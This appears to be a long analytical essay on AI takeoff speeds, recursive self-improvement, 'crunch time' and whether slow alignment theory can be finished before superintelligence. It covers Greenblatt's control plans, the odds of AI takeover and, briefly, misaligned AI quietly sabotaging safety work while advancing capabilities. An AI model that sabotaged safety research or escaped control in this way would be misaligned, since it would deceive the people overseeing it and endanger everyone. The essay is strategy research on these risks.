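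In 2021, Yudkowsky's first complaint about Christiano's essay was that it is disingenuous to say AI changes the world sooner under a slow takeoff, as defenders of that view like to do. The change comes sooner relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, but that date depends on how one thinks ability grows as developers scale AI up. He said that people who believe in a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later, counting from 2021. On the graph he thought correct, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks and reaches its own peak later. In the example, that might mean arrival in mid-2033 and superintelligence in 2038. Theorists would then gain four years at human pace and three and a half more years of help from AI.

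Which date to hold fixed when comparing takeoff speeds depends on which date the evidence is about. Someone who has estimated how much computing power superintelligence needs, and when companies will have it, should hold the deadline fixed. Most forecasts of 2026 extend trends in what AI can do as a researcher or programmer, so they are better evidence about arrival. People can estimate arrival better as it gets closer, and once it has happened, a slower takeoff can only push the deadline back. Anyone who accepts the shortest forecasts should therefore most want to know how fast takeoff will be.

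### How software alone could drive a takeoff

AI can speed up its own development by earning money that pays for more chips, helping to design better ones, or improving the software that runs on them. New chips need factories and data centres, which take a long time to build, but a company that finds a more efficient algorithm can use it on the chips it already has. If software improvements alone make AI progress faster and faster, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

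Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI that can do its research. A discovery that doubles the efficiency of its AI lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next doubling. But researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so twice as many of them get less than twice as much done. They also find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

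Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual way of modelling this, which comes from the economics of ordinary technological progress. Write *q* for efficiency and *L* for the number of researchers. Then *q* grows at the rate

d*q*/d*t* = *k* · *L*^λ · *q*^(1−β),

where *k* is a constant, λ (at most 1) is lower the more researchers duplicate one another's work, and β (above 0) is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. If all the researchers are AIs on a fixed number of chips, *L* is proportional to *q*, and the right-hand side becomes a constant times *q*^(1+λ−β). Progress keeps accelerating if that exponent is above 1, which is so exactly when λ is greater than β.

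If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5 (invented values), and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, each later doubling takes about 81% as long as the one before, so the second takes just under five months and the third about four. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last and the explosion fizzles out. The model leaves out any gain in how clever each AI researcher is, so Ord calls it a model of an explosion in labour and treats it as something like a lower bound.

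In the first case the doubling times add up to 32 months, so in theory infinitely many doublings happen in under three years, which nobody believes. Ord explains the error by pointing to the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. A company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help to build the next. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and ability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain in each round.

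Growth can still be extremely fast. If each round adds the square of the current level, a system at level 10 goes to 110, then to 12,210, then to about 149 million. With a generation time of three months, these three rounds take nine months. A minimum generation time therefore sets a minimum length for a takeoff, which depends on the kind of improvement. Training a large model from scratch may take months, whereas adjusting an existing model, or the software around it, takes much less time.

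Generation time also matters to one of Yudkowsky's arguments. Christiano had argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was good at it, so people would see the change coming. Yudkowsky answered that the gap might be a month, or an hour. He compared it to a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently when each neutron produces 1.001 new ones on average than when it produces 0.999. The difference shows up quickly in a pile because neutron generations are so short. A quantity that grows by 0.1% per generation becomes about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 generations, but if each generation of AI improvement took a month, 10,000 of them would take more than 800 years. An AI feedback loop just past the threshold would therefore look much like one just short of it for a long time, unless the generations were very short or the gain from each soon became large.

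### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used published data to estimate how strong the self-improvement loop was in September 2026. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. In their model, it would if the product of three numbers exceeded 1.

One number is the return to research, or how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. The economists set this at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and chips. Another is how much a gain in efficiency adds to ability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The remaining number, how much research effort a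 company gains from one more index point, then has to be greater than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%.

Nobody has directly measured how much engineers' productivity rises with each point a model gains. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when nobody had shown that AI sped up engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. The economists think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, but even the reported gain falls short of 15% a point, which would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

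The economists conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger. The first half of that conclusion is uncertain. They cite other estimates of algorithmic progress, one of which has efficiency growing tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else in the calculation changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the estimated gain of 9%. The true gain could also be far below 9%, because the fourfold figure is the engineers' own guess. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so it would hide any recent rise, and the economists expect there has been one.

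The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI in November does not settle whether the company has reached the threshold, beyond which it would go on accelerating without more people or chips. A company can work 1.7 times faster because of AI even if each further gain in AI is too small to cause another of the same size.

Even a loop above the threshold could stall. In 2024, by one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips does not, more and more of them will have to wait to run experiments. Newer algorithms may also help only at larger scale, in which case they would bring little improvement until the company had more computing power for training. And AI may be good at improving only part of the system. Suppose two processes each use half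 of the computing power, and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing. The whole system becomes at most twice as efficient, and progress stops until AI learns to improve the other process.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than in all abilities in the near term. Progress would be fastest where a machine can check the answer, as in software or mathematics. This could be bad for alignment theorists, because AI might improve itself quickly enough to shorten the window while giving little help with questions that have no automatic check, such as what it means for a system to have a goal.

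### How long a software explosion might last

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year once AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 20% chance to more than ten years of progress in the same time. Three years of progress at the recent pace is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and the models of 2026.

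The AI Futures Project's November forecasts fit the quicker end of that range. But anyone who expects a quick takeoff because AI research is speeding up at Anthropic is relying on the same uncertain estimate that moved the arrival date earlier. If the speed-up due to AI is nearer the bottom of METR's range, arrival is later and the takeoff is probably slower. Early arrival and a short window would therefore tend to occur together, which is worse for theorists than if they were independent.

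In 2021 Christiano, who is known for expecting a slow takeoff, told Yudkowsky that once AI had made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, it might take six months to double the speed again, and then three. If the halving continued, all the later doublings would fit into one year. He expected the approach to that point to be slow, with years in which coding assistants went from poor to slightly less poor and people spent ever larger sums on them. Theorists could gain a good deal from those years, but most of those years fall before arrival as defined here, so they lengthen A, not W.

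### A slow takeoff also brings more researchers

A slow takeoff seems good for alignment theory, or at worst neutral, but it may also make today's theorists less important. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that in a slow takeoff the public would come to see AI safety as urgent, perhaps as urgent as climate change, and that hundreds of times more work might go into it than before. Researchers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Early research matters most if none of this happens, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people doing technical work now to plan for a fast takeoff. But they say people who choose strategy should not do the same, because their choices could affect how fast the takeoff is, and a slow one is better.

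A larger workforce helps less with a problem that researchers must solve one step at a time. Suppose a theory needs five years of such steps. If hundreds of newcomers begin in 2029, they finish in 2034, the deadline in the slow-takeoff example. If a handful of people begin in 2027, they finish in 2032, and the newcomers can spend the last two years applying the result. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge the advantage of sequential work but think the extra research would outweigh it. Their view seems right for most safety research but doubtful for agent foundations.

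The advice also depends on which date is fixed. If superintelligence comes in 2034 regardless of takeoff speed, theorists have seven years even with a fast takeoff, and can finish a five-year theory when few other people have done anything. If arrival is instead fixed at 2029, a fast takeoff leaves them three years. They then have no time to finish the theory in the case where it is most needed, unless AI can speed up the work or use a half-finished version.

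Buck Shlegeris, in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), thought takeoff speed should affect which problems people choose as well as how valuable it is to solve them. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so people who are already worried will do most of the alignment research. They can pick a technical problem and try to solve it. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems will first appear in weaker commercial systems, and companies will work on them for their own reasons. People who are already worried then have to guess which problems the companies will neglect.

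His example was well-known proposals for supervising advanced AI, such as having two systems debate before a judge or using current models to help check future ones. He had come to think that developers would obviously try simple versions of these unprompted. Theory about what a goal is, or how an agent should reason about its own choices, brings in little money, so by his standard it is a good candidate for work that companies will leave undone. But that is a reason to work on it only if someone would use the result.

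A commenter on *Why I funded PIBBSS* raised that doubt. A slow takeoff, he argued, would make alignment much easier, and all the prominent approaches already depend on one. Even if agent foundations succeeded, companies would go ahead with the easier methods. "If takeoff is slow we're probably fine", he wrote, and "if it's fast we die". On this view, agent foundations makes little difference in either case. He allowed two exceptions, both of which he thought unlikely. Researchers might find evidence of a coming fast takeoff strong enough to make companies pause, or theorists might find a method so good that companies preferred it even when they had time for the others.

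The funder replied that takeoff speed mattered less to his decision than the time until AGI or the chance of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability after which existing alignment methods stop working. He thought agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. In the first, AI progress stalls for years, giving people time to design reliable agents. In the second, people build AI systems just good enough to do alignment research, stop anyone from building superintelligence, and have those systems work on alignment while human theorists judge the results.

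The reader found the second situation the best argument for agent foundations he had heard, but he thought people should hold off on slow research until they knew they had the extra time, since the decisive period still seemed likely to come soon. Waiting is sensible for work that can expand quickly, but work that has to proceed in sequence can't make up the lost time. If a halt to superintelligence development began in 2029 and lasted four years, a theory that needed six years of human work would be ready in time if theorists had started in 2027, and two years late if they had waited for the halt.

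## Crunch time: what it is, whether it has begun and whether it can be stretched

AI safety researchers call the decisive period "crunch time", but they have used the term for different stretches of time. Anyone who plans to save their effort for crunch time needs to know when it starts and how long it lasts.

### Counting back from the deadline, or forward from automation

In 2021 Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, examined a claim he sometimes heard, that people will do most of the alignment work in the last few years before the deadline. He called this period, which might be a few months or a few years, "final crunch time", and used "crunch time" for the whole century. He reasoned that if the claim is right, the main job in 2021 was to prepare the people who would be working at the end. They would need access to the most advanced AI systems and positions from which companies would use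 their results. By then they should also have learned the fields they would need and know how much rest makes them most productive.

Tyre also expected alignment research to change. It was mostly theoretical in 2021. One reason he gave was that some researchers thought a fix for a visible failure would not carry over to more capable systems, so only a deep theory would be enough. The other was that researchers had no powerful systems to experiment on. In the last years they would have such systems, and Tyre noted that theory often follows practical skill. He imagined people trying alignment methods on fairly powerful AI and then building theory from what they saw.

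Cotra uses the term more narrowly. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, she said crunch time starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company, and ends when AI becomes too powerful to control. She thought it might last about 12 months by default, though she also mentioned two and six years. The AI systems might not be very dangerous at the start, but progress that people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months.

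Tyre counts back from the deadline, so there is a final crunch time however AI develops. Cotra counts forward from the automation of research. If people lose control before research is automated, as in Kokotajlo's example of persuasive AI that ruins public debate, Cotra's crunch time never happens, and Tyre's happens before AI can do much research. Cotra's definition is easier to use because people could in principle see research being automated, but they can't tell when they are two years from a deadline whose date they don't know.

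From here on, crunch time means the period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research and people can still steer the outcome. This is close to Cotra's meaning. But AI may greatly speed up research before it can do most of that research alone, so crunch time can begin somewhat before arrival. It ends at the deadline.

### What crunch time has to be like to be useful

Cotra wants people to use AI labour during crunch time to protect against the next generation of AI. The work would include alignment, finding and patching security flaws, defending against engineered diseases and helping people make better collective decisions. According to Wiblin, every major AI company has essentially this safety plan. Cotra knows that it sounds crazy to expect the source of a problem to solve it, but points out that people have often used a technology against the dangers it created, as police did when they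 used cars to catch criminals who had them too. She is fairly optimistic about the plan, provided several things go right.

Cotra wants crunch time to last at least six months or a year, even without any extraordinary effort to slow AI development down. If AI went from some threshold of generality to superintelligence in days or weeks, people would probably not notice until it was too late.

Even with a year, people have to notice that crunch time has begun. A company with a large lead could keep its best systems to itself and sell products only slightly better than its rivals'. Cotra thinks crunch time will probably start fairly openly, because the leading companies are close together and their investors want revenue, but she is unsure what happens after that. She would like companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they release anything.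 Even those scores might not persuade anyone, since AI systems keep reaching the top of each benchmark without being able to take over the world. The share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews would be more informative, because it shows how far people have stepped out of the process.

She also thinks the evidence has to be public, because rumours at San Francisco parties do not move governments, and a small agency might struggle to interpret the data or get anyone to listen. An alarm would work better if well-known sceptics could examine the figures and change their minds publicly. One reader of Tyre's post worried that unless people settled in advance who would declare crunch time, they would spend much of it arguing about whether it had begun.

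To help during crunch time, AI has to be good at more than AI research. In Cotra's unlucky case, it is very good at making the next generation learn more efficiently and useless at everything else. People then know for six months that they are in crunch time but get no help from the systems that caused it. At the end, the narrow systems stumble on a design that quickly becomes superintelligent. Wiblin added another unlucky case, in which AI can design a dangerous virus before it can design a defence against it.

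Cotra's partial remedy is to use the AI's skill at AI research to give it the skills it lacks. She also suggests that people specialise now in whatever AI will be worst at during crunch time, such as building stockpiles of protective equipment, which takes a long time however clever the planner is. Theorists could justify slow work in the same way, but a stockpile is useful because it is ready when the emergency starts. Theory that is still years from completion would help only if it were useful unfinished or if AI could finish it. Cotra also says that having only 12 months should push people towards quick projects, at crunch time if not before.

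Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies will not redirect enough AI labour. A company whose AIs could do the work of 100,000 very capable people might assign the equivalent of 100 to safety. That could still be more than its human safety staff, but it would be small next to the effort going into more powerful AI. Wiblin notes that no company has committed to a figure. Each will be under great pressure from its rivals. An agreement among companies to give half of their computing power to safety might break antitrust law. A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research, and inspectors expert enough to apply it. Large organisations are bad at sudden changes, so Cotra would like the safety share to rise steadily before crunch time.

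Outside funders could pay for some of the work. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thought the organisation might need to spend billions of dollars on AI labour very quickly. But the leading company might refuse to sell access to its best systems, or the price of computing power might rise sharply. A funder could protect itself against high prices by owning chips or shares in chip companies. It would also have to decide faster. At Open Philanthropy a proposal might pass through as many as four layers of people before approval, and Cotra doubted that a process built for ordinary grants would suit a billion-dollar one.

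AI systems with goals of their own might also help build better AI while quietly doing bad work on safety. Cotra considers this plausible but less likely, since she expects methods for controlling untrustworthy AI to work reasonably well on early systems. If those methods failed, she says, people would have to do the safety work without AI's help, even if they managed to slow AI development. Human theorists would then be most valuable.

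### Whether it has begun

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to its own AI, but that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and develops its own successor without people, had not arrived. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by September OpenAI was claiming its AI agents did three days of work for every one that its human researchers did. On 14 October the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". The blogger therandomarchivist, who quotes Brin's remark in *2027*, adds that OpenAI rated a November model "High" for its ability to improve AI.

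These accounts come from the companies themselves. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Its only payment was free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

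The estimate depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR counted models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Possible explanations are that Anthropic's older scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

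METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what employees had claimed a few months earlier with a different model. But the company as a whole moved only about twice as fast, probably in part because people overrate their own gains. If they did get twelve times as much done, something else must be holding the company back, such as the number of chips available for experiments.

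Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, which the company crosses when AI ability improves twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own research is a plausible cause. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR's report, in a system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model), and at about 1.7 in a later card. In an early November filing for its public share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already had. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She added that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a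 year.

The central estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2 to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, but it is far below the pace Cotra imagined in 2025, which was at least ten years of progress in a year or two. In the interview's sense, then, crunch time had not begun by November. People were still in control of the research, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, understood METR to be saying that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In the broader sense, crunch time had arguably begun at Anthropic, if a doubling counts as greatly speeding up research.

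By Tyre's definition, whether final crunch time has begun depends on the deadline. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whom Mowshowitz quotes, is "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. If he is right to worry, final crunch time is well under way and may be nearly over, but if governments delay superintelligence until 2040, it has hardly started.

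METR's visit also tested whether people would notice the acceleration. METR, an outside group, saw it and reported it a week after leaving. It could do this because it had seen the scores of models that Anthropic had not released. From the released models alone, Mowshowitz says, one could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In comments reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That fear is reasonable, but the removal leaves sceptics with little to examine, so the public alarm that Cotra hoped for would have to rely on trust in METR.

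### What it would take to make it longer

Crunch time has no fixed length. Cotra's guess of 12 months assumes that companies put nearly all of their AI labour into building better AI. A pause would cut that share to zero, and she points out that any share in between is also possible. Given a clear warning, she would vote to make the transition at least ten times longer, so that it took 10 or 20 years. She would rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years, because restarting could bring a sudden jump. She might let AI become a little more capable first, if developers could steer the growth towards skills such as defence against disease.

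The last section's model of research, in which progress was proportional to *L*^λ for *L* researchers, gives a rough idea of the effort this requires. If a company keeps only a fraction *f* of its AI workers on AI research throughout crunch time, progress follows the same path at *f*^λ times the speed, so it takes 1/*f*^λ times as long. With the earlier invented value of 0.8 for λ, the 12 months change as follows.

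| Share of AI workers still improving AI | Length of crunch time |
|---|---|
| 99.9% (Cotra's 100 out of 100,000 on safety) | 12 months and about 7 hours |
| 50% | about 21 months |
| 10% | about 6 years |
| 5.6% | 10 years |

Even an equal split of AI labour would not double the time. To get ten years, a company would have to move about 94% of that labour to other work. The calculation leaves out computing power, and a company that moved the labour but kept its chips on capability experiments would slow down less. The calculation also assumes that every leading company does the same. If only one did, its rivals would reach superintelligence on the original schedule.

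### Who could supply the extra time

The length of crunch time therefore depends largely on who is willing to cooperate. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much political will they need. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B the United States government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C the leading company uses its own lead, which may be two to nine months, to make its AI safe enough to take over the safety work, and Greenblatt expects the result to be "janky". In Plan D the company's leaders hardly care about misalignment risk, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.

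If a company's lead is only months, it matters when the company uses them. It could pause as soon as it might be unable to control a smarter AI. For most versions of Plan C, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends continuing past that point and accepting some risk of losing control early on, so that more time remains to make the handover to AI safe. A month used early is not available later, when the AI could do more of the work.

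In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed version of the most ambitious option, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also names Greenblatt among the people behind it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which researchers work on alignment while governments spread the power that AI brings and keep their decisions reversible. Even with this slowdown, change is very fast. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in the scenario the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo calls it the least bad plan he knows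 of.

Such an agreement has to limit research on algorithms as well as chips. One critic argued that a small laboratory might discover a much more efficient way for AI to learn, and that *Plan A* does nothing to prevent this. A defender called that overstated, because the plan includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic research. Whether those efforts would work depends partly on how much algorithmic progress requires large amounts of computing power. A commenter who largely agreed with the plan's low estimate of the threat from small laboratories thought about 90% of it does. Small laboratories would then have few chances to make such a discovery, though one might be enough to undermine the agreement.

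### Pauses and calls for them in 2026

AI companies began asking for slower progress in 2026, usually while continuing to compete. In June Anthropic asked developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case AI began to build its own successors (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and President Donald Trump did not. After METR's report, Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Lifland's group wanted an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

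Amodei had been asking others to act, but on 30 November he described steps Anthropic had taken itself. It had delayed the first stage of training its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it got better at spotting misuse. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

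He also described a speed limit on AI that improves AI, which he compared to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

The effect of such a wait depends on how many generations of AI fit into crunch time. Suppose crunch time lasts 12 months and each generation takes three. A 14-day wait after each generation adds eight weeks, and a 90-day wait adds nearly a year. If each generation takes only one month, there are twelve of them, and a 90-day wait after each adds about three years. So the rule would add the most delay when AI was improving fastest. These figures are upper limits, because older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait. Anthropic's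 wait exempts safety research, so for two weeks its best model can work on alignment but not on its own successor. The rule therefore shifts some AI labour to safety research without anyone setting a quota.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That is about the lead Greenblatt assumes in Plan C, and a company that gives up six weeks of it has little lead left. Google had released four models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to keep the regulators themselves in check, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Both problems are real and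 are reasons to design the law carefully, but they do not show that crunch time would be long enough without one.

### Whether ten years would be enough

The strongest disagreement is about what people could do with the extra time. According to Shlegeris, Yudkowsky thinks humanity would be doomed even with a ten-year pause in which people could use human-level AI to work on aligning superintelligence. Shlegeris disagrees. He argues that if AI systems about as good as human experts exist for several years, everyone will see how important AI is. Researchers can use those systems for alignment work, study when they start to misbehave, and give them jobs that nobody would trust to a superintelligence. He thinks the systems might be dangerous, but that people could probably control them. He still puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

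Someone on MIRI's side of the argument answered with a story about dragons. A city raises a baby dragon that is too weak to do harm, and its keepers learn all they can from it. Once the dragon is strong enough to burn the city, whatever the keepers learned has to be right the first time, whether the dragon took a day or a decade to grow up. The story is a good reply to the view that gradual progress removes the problem. But it does not show that ten years of watching the dragon are worthless, since the keepers' chance of being right the first time surely depends on what they have learned.

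Another participant, who was sympathetic to MIRI, thought Shlegeris had slightly misread Yudkowsky. He said Yudkowsky would probably still bet against humanity after a ten-year pause, but would give it noticeably better odds. Yudkowsky's pessimism would come from doubting that researchers would do what long-term control requires, and from believing that companies are not directing AI at the right kind of intellectual work, a sort of technical philosophy. The participant thought there was about a 60% chance that alignment needs such philosophy, that people can hand only part of it to AI, and that the rest takes a lot of calendar time however many people work on it. He thought even a 15% chance of this would justify an indefinite pause.

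The reply was that a 15% chance that alignment needs a long pause makes one desirable but not achievable. If people probably won't get a long pause, they might do best to focus on the other 85% of cases, in which alignment does not need so much time. The same reasoning applies to a theorist choosing what to work on. Slow human theory matters most if alignment needs that kind of philosophy, and it has its full value only if people also get enough time to finish. If these two conditions are independent and the chance of getting enough time is, say, one in five, both hold about 12% of the time under the 60% estimate and 3% under the 15% estimate.

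## How many years of research fit into the time available

Even a short crunch time could contain many years of research if AI did the research fast enough. Premise 4 of the argument against theory, that research runs at human speed until the time runs out, rules this out. How much that matters depends on how long crunch time lasts and how much of the research can be sped up.

### Work that people can share out and work that they cannot

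Reading a thousand records of AI misbehaviour is parallel work, so ten people will finish about ten times sooner than one. Ten people gain much less by sharing a proof in which each lemma depends on the one before, because that work is mostly serial. Serial research time is the calendar time a problem takes, however many researchers work on it, because each step has to wait for the last.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a 2022 note that alignment research is short of serial time, meaning time for work that can't be sped up by adding people. He was answering researchers who admitted that their work made AI more capable but thought it helped alignment even more. In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them divide into pieces that each take one person five years, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 divide into four pieces that each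 take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings AGI two years closer would then guarantee failure, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work.

The numbers are invented, but Soares expected real alignment work to divide roughly like this. Many people can study the behavior of present AI systems in parallel, while theory is more serial. He doubted that anyone could have developed general relativity, or rebuilt algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without spending years alone reworking the concepts. Sometimes a whole field has to grow up around slightly wrong concepts before a new generation knows enough to replace them. Soares thought that if alignment needs three such rounds, people would struggle to fit them into five years, however many researchers joined once the danger was obvious.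 This answers Cotton-Barratt and Ord's hope that a slow takeoff would bring in hundreds of times more work.

### How serial theory really is

One critic noticed that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics or theoretical science, which are unusually serial. Engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. A defender replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once someone works that out, large numbers of engineers could help. This seems right, and it limits Soares's claim to the early, conceptual part of the work, which includes agent foundations.

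Another reader found the note persuasive only if success requires a complete theory. People might instead develop practical methods that are good enough for present systems, then use those systems to improve the methods before building more capable ones. Theoretical research would still have to be done serially, but it would be less necessary.

A critic of MIRI's general pessimism had seen no evidence that alignment must need a lot of serial work, and asked for some. He guessed that fewer than 500 people had ever worked on the problem. Since the best researchers are rare, increasing that number a hundredfold should bring in much better ones.

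Adding researchers can shorten a step that is slow because it depends on luck, but not one that is slow because each person needs time to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher needs four years to learn a subject and then waits an average of six for the right idea, with the same chance of finding it each month. One researcher takes ten years on average. Six working independently take an average of five, because the first of them to find the idea does so on average one year after they finish learning. Sixty take about 4.1 years, and no number of researchers takes less than four.

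*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, an online discussion that starts from Soares's distinction, contains suggestions for shortening both. One contributor proposed setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams and expected perhaps 1% to succeed. Others suggested giving each theorist tutors and assistants, or someone to cook and mow the lawn. A former academic warned that good teams are hard to form. He estimated a chance of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent researchers would see a new problem in a similar way and get on well enough to make each other more productive.

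So some of theory is probably serial, but nobody has measured how much. In the calculations below, S counts only the sequential part.

### The formula

AI could shorten serial research time in a way that extra people cannot, by thinking faster. A step that takes a person a year would take a single AI about a week if it did the same thinking 50 times as fast. Let s be the factor by which AI speeds up the sequential work of theory after arrival. The number of years of human-pace theory that fit before the deadline is then

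A + s × W if W is positive, and

A + W if W is negative.

Theorists work at their own pace for the A years until AI that can speed up their work arrives, so each of those years counts as one year of research. Each year between arrival and the deadline counts as s years. If the deadline comes before arrival, s has no effect because theorists get no AI help before the deadline. Theory is ready in time if the total is at least S, the years of research it needs.

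Suppose AI arrives in three years and theory needs fifteen (A = 3, S = 15). When AI arrives, theorists still have twelve years of work to do. They can finish within the window only if s is at least (S − A) / W, which here is 12 / W.

| Length of the window | Speed-up needed | Speed-up needed if AI labour reaches theory six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 24 | No speed-up is enough |
| One year | 12 | 24 |
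| Two years | 6 | 8 |
| Five years | 2.4 | about 2.7 |

The last column assumes that nobody does any theory during the delay. If human theorists carry on at their own pace, the 24 becomes 23. Such a delay is plausible if companies are as slow to redirect AI labour as Cotra fears. *Can we safely automate alignment research* also raises the possibility that AI will automate its own development well before it can help with science in general, and much of the time for alignment may be gone before that help arrives.

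Each month of the window is worth s months of ordinary work, so at a speed-up of 12, a month's delay loses a year's worth of theory. The years before arrival matter less, because if all theorists stopped work until AI arrived, the speed-up needed in a one-year window would rise only from 12 to 15. This supports theorists who would save their effort for crunch time, provided AI could start on the theory without them.

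### Why a twelvefold speed-up is hard to get

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole can go. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the sequential work *k* times faster, and the rest still goes at human pace. Work that used to take one year now takes 1 − *p* years for the slow part and *p*/*k* years for the fast part. The overall speed-up is therefore

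s = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

A value of 50 for *k* is optimistic but not arbitrary. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in that speed, and better coordination accounts for some of the rest. Greenblatt and Lifland think the first automated researchers might be fewer and slower. If *k* is 50 and arrival is three years away, the formula gives the following.

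| Share of the work sped up 50 times | Overall speed-up, s | Years of theory done with a one-year window | Years of theory done with a five-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 7.6 | 26.1 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 11.5 | 45.4 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 17.5 | 75.5 |
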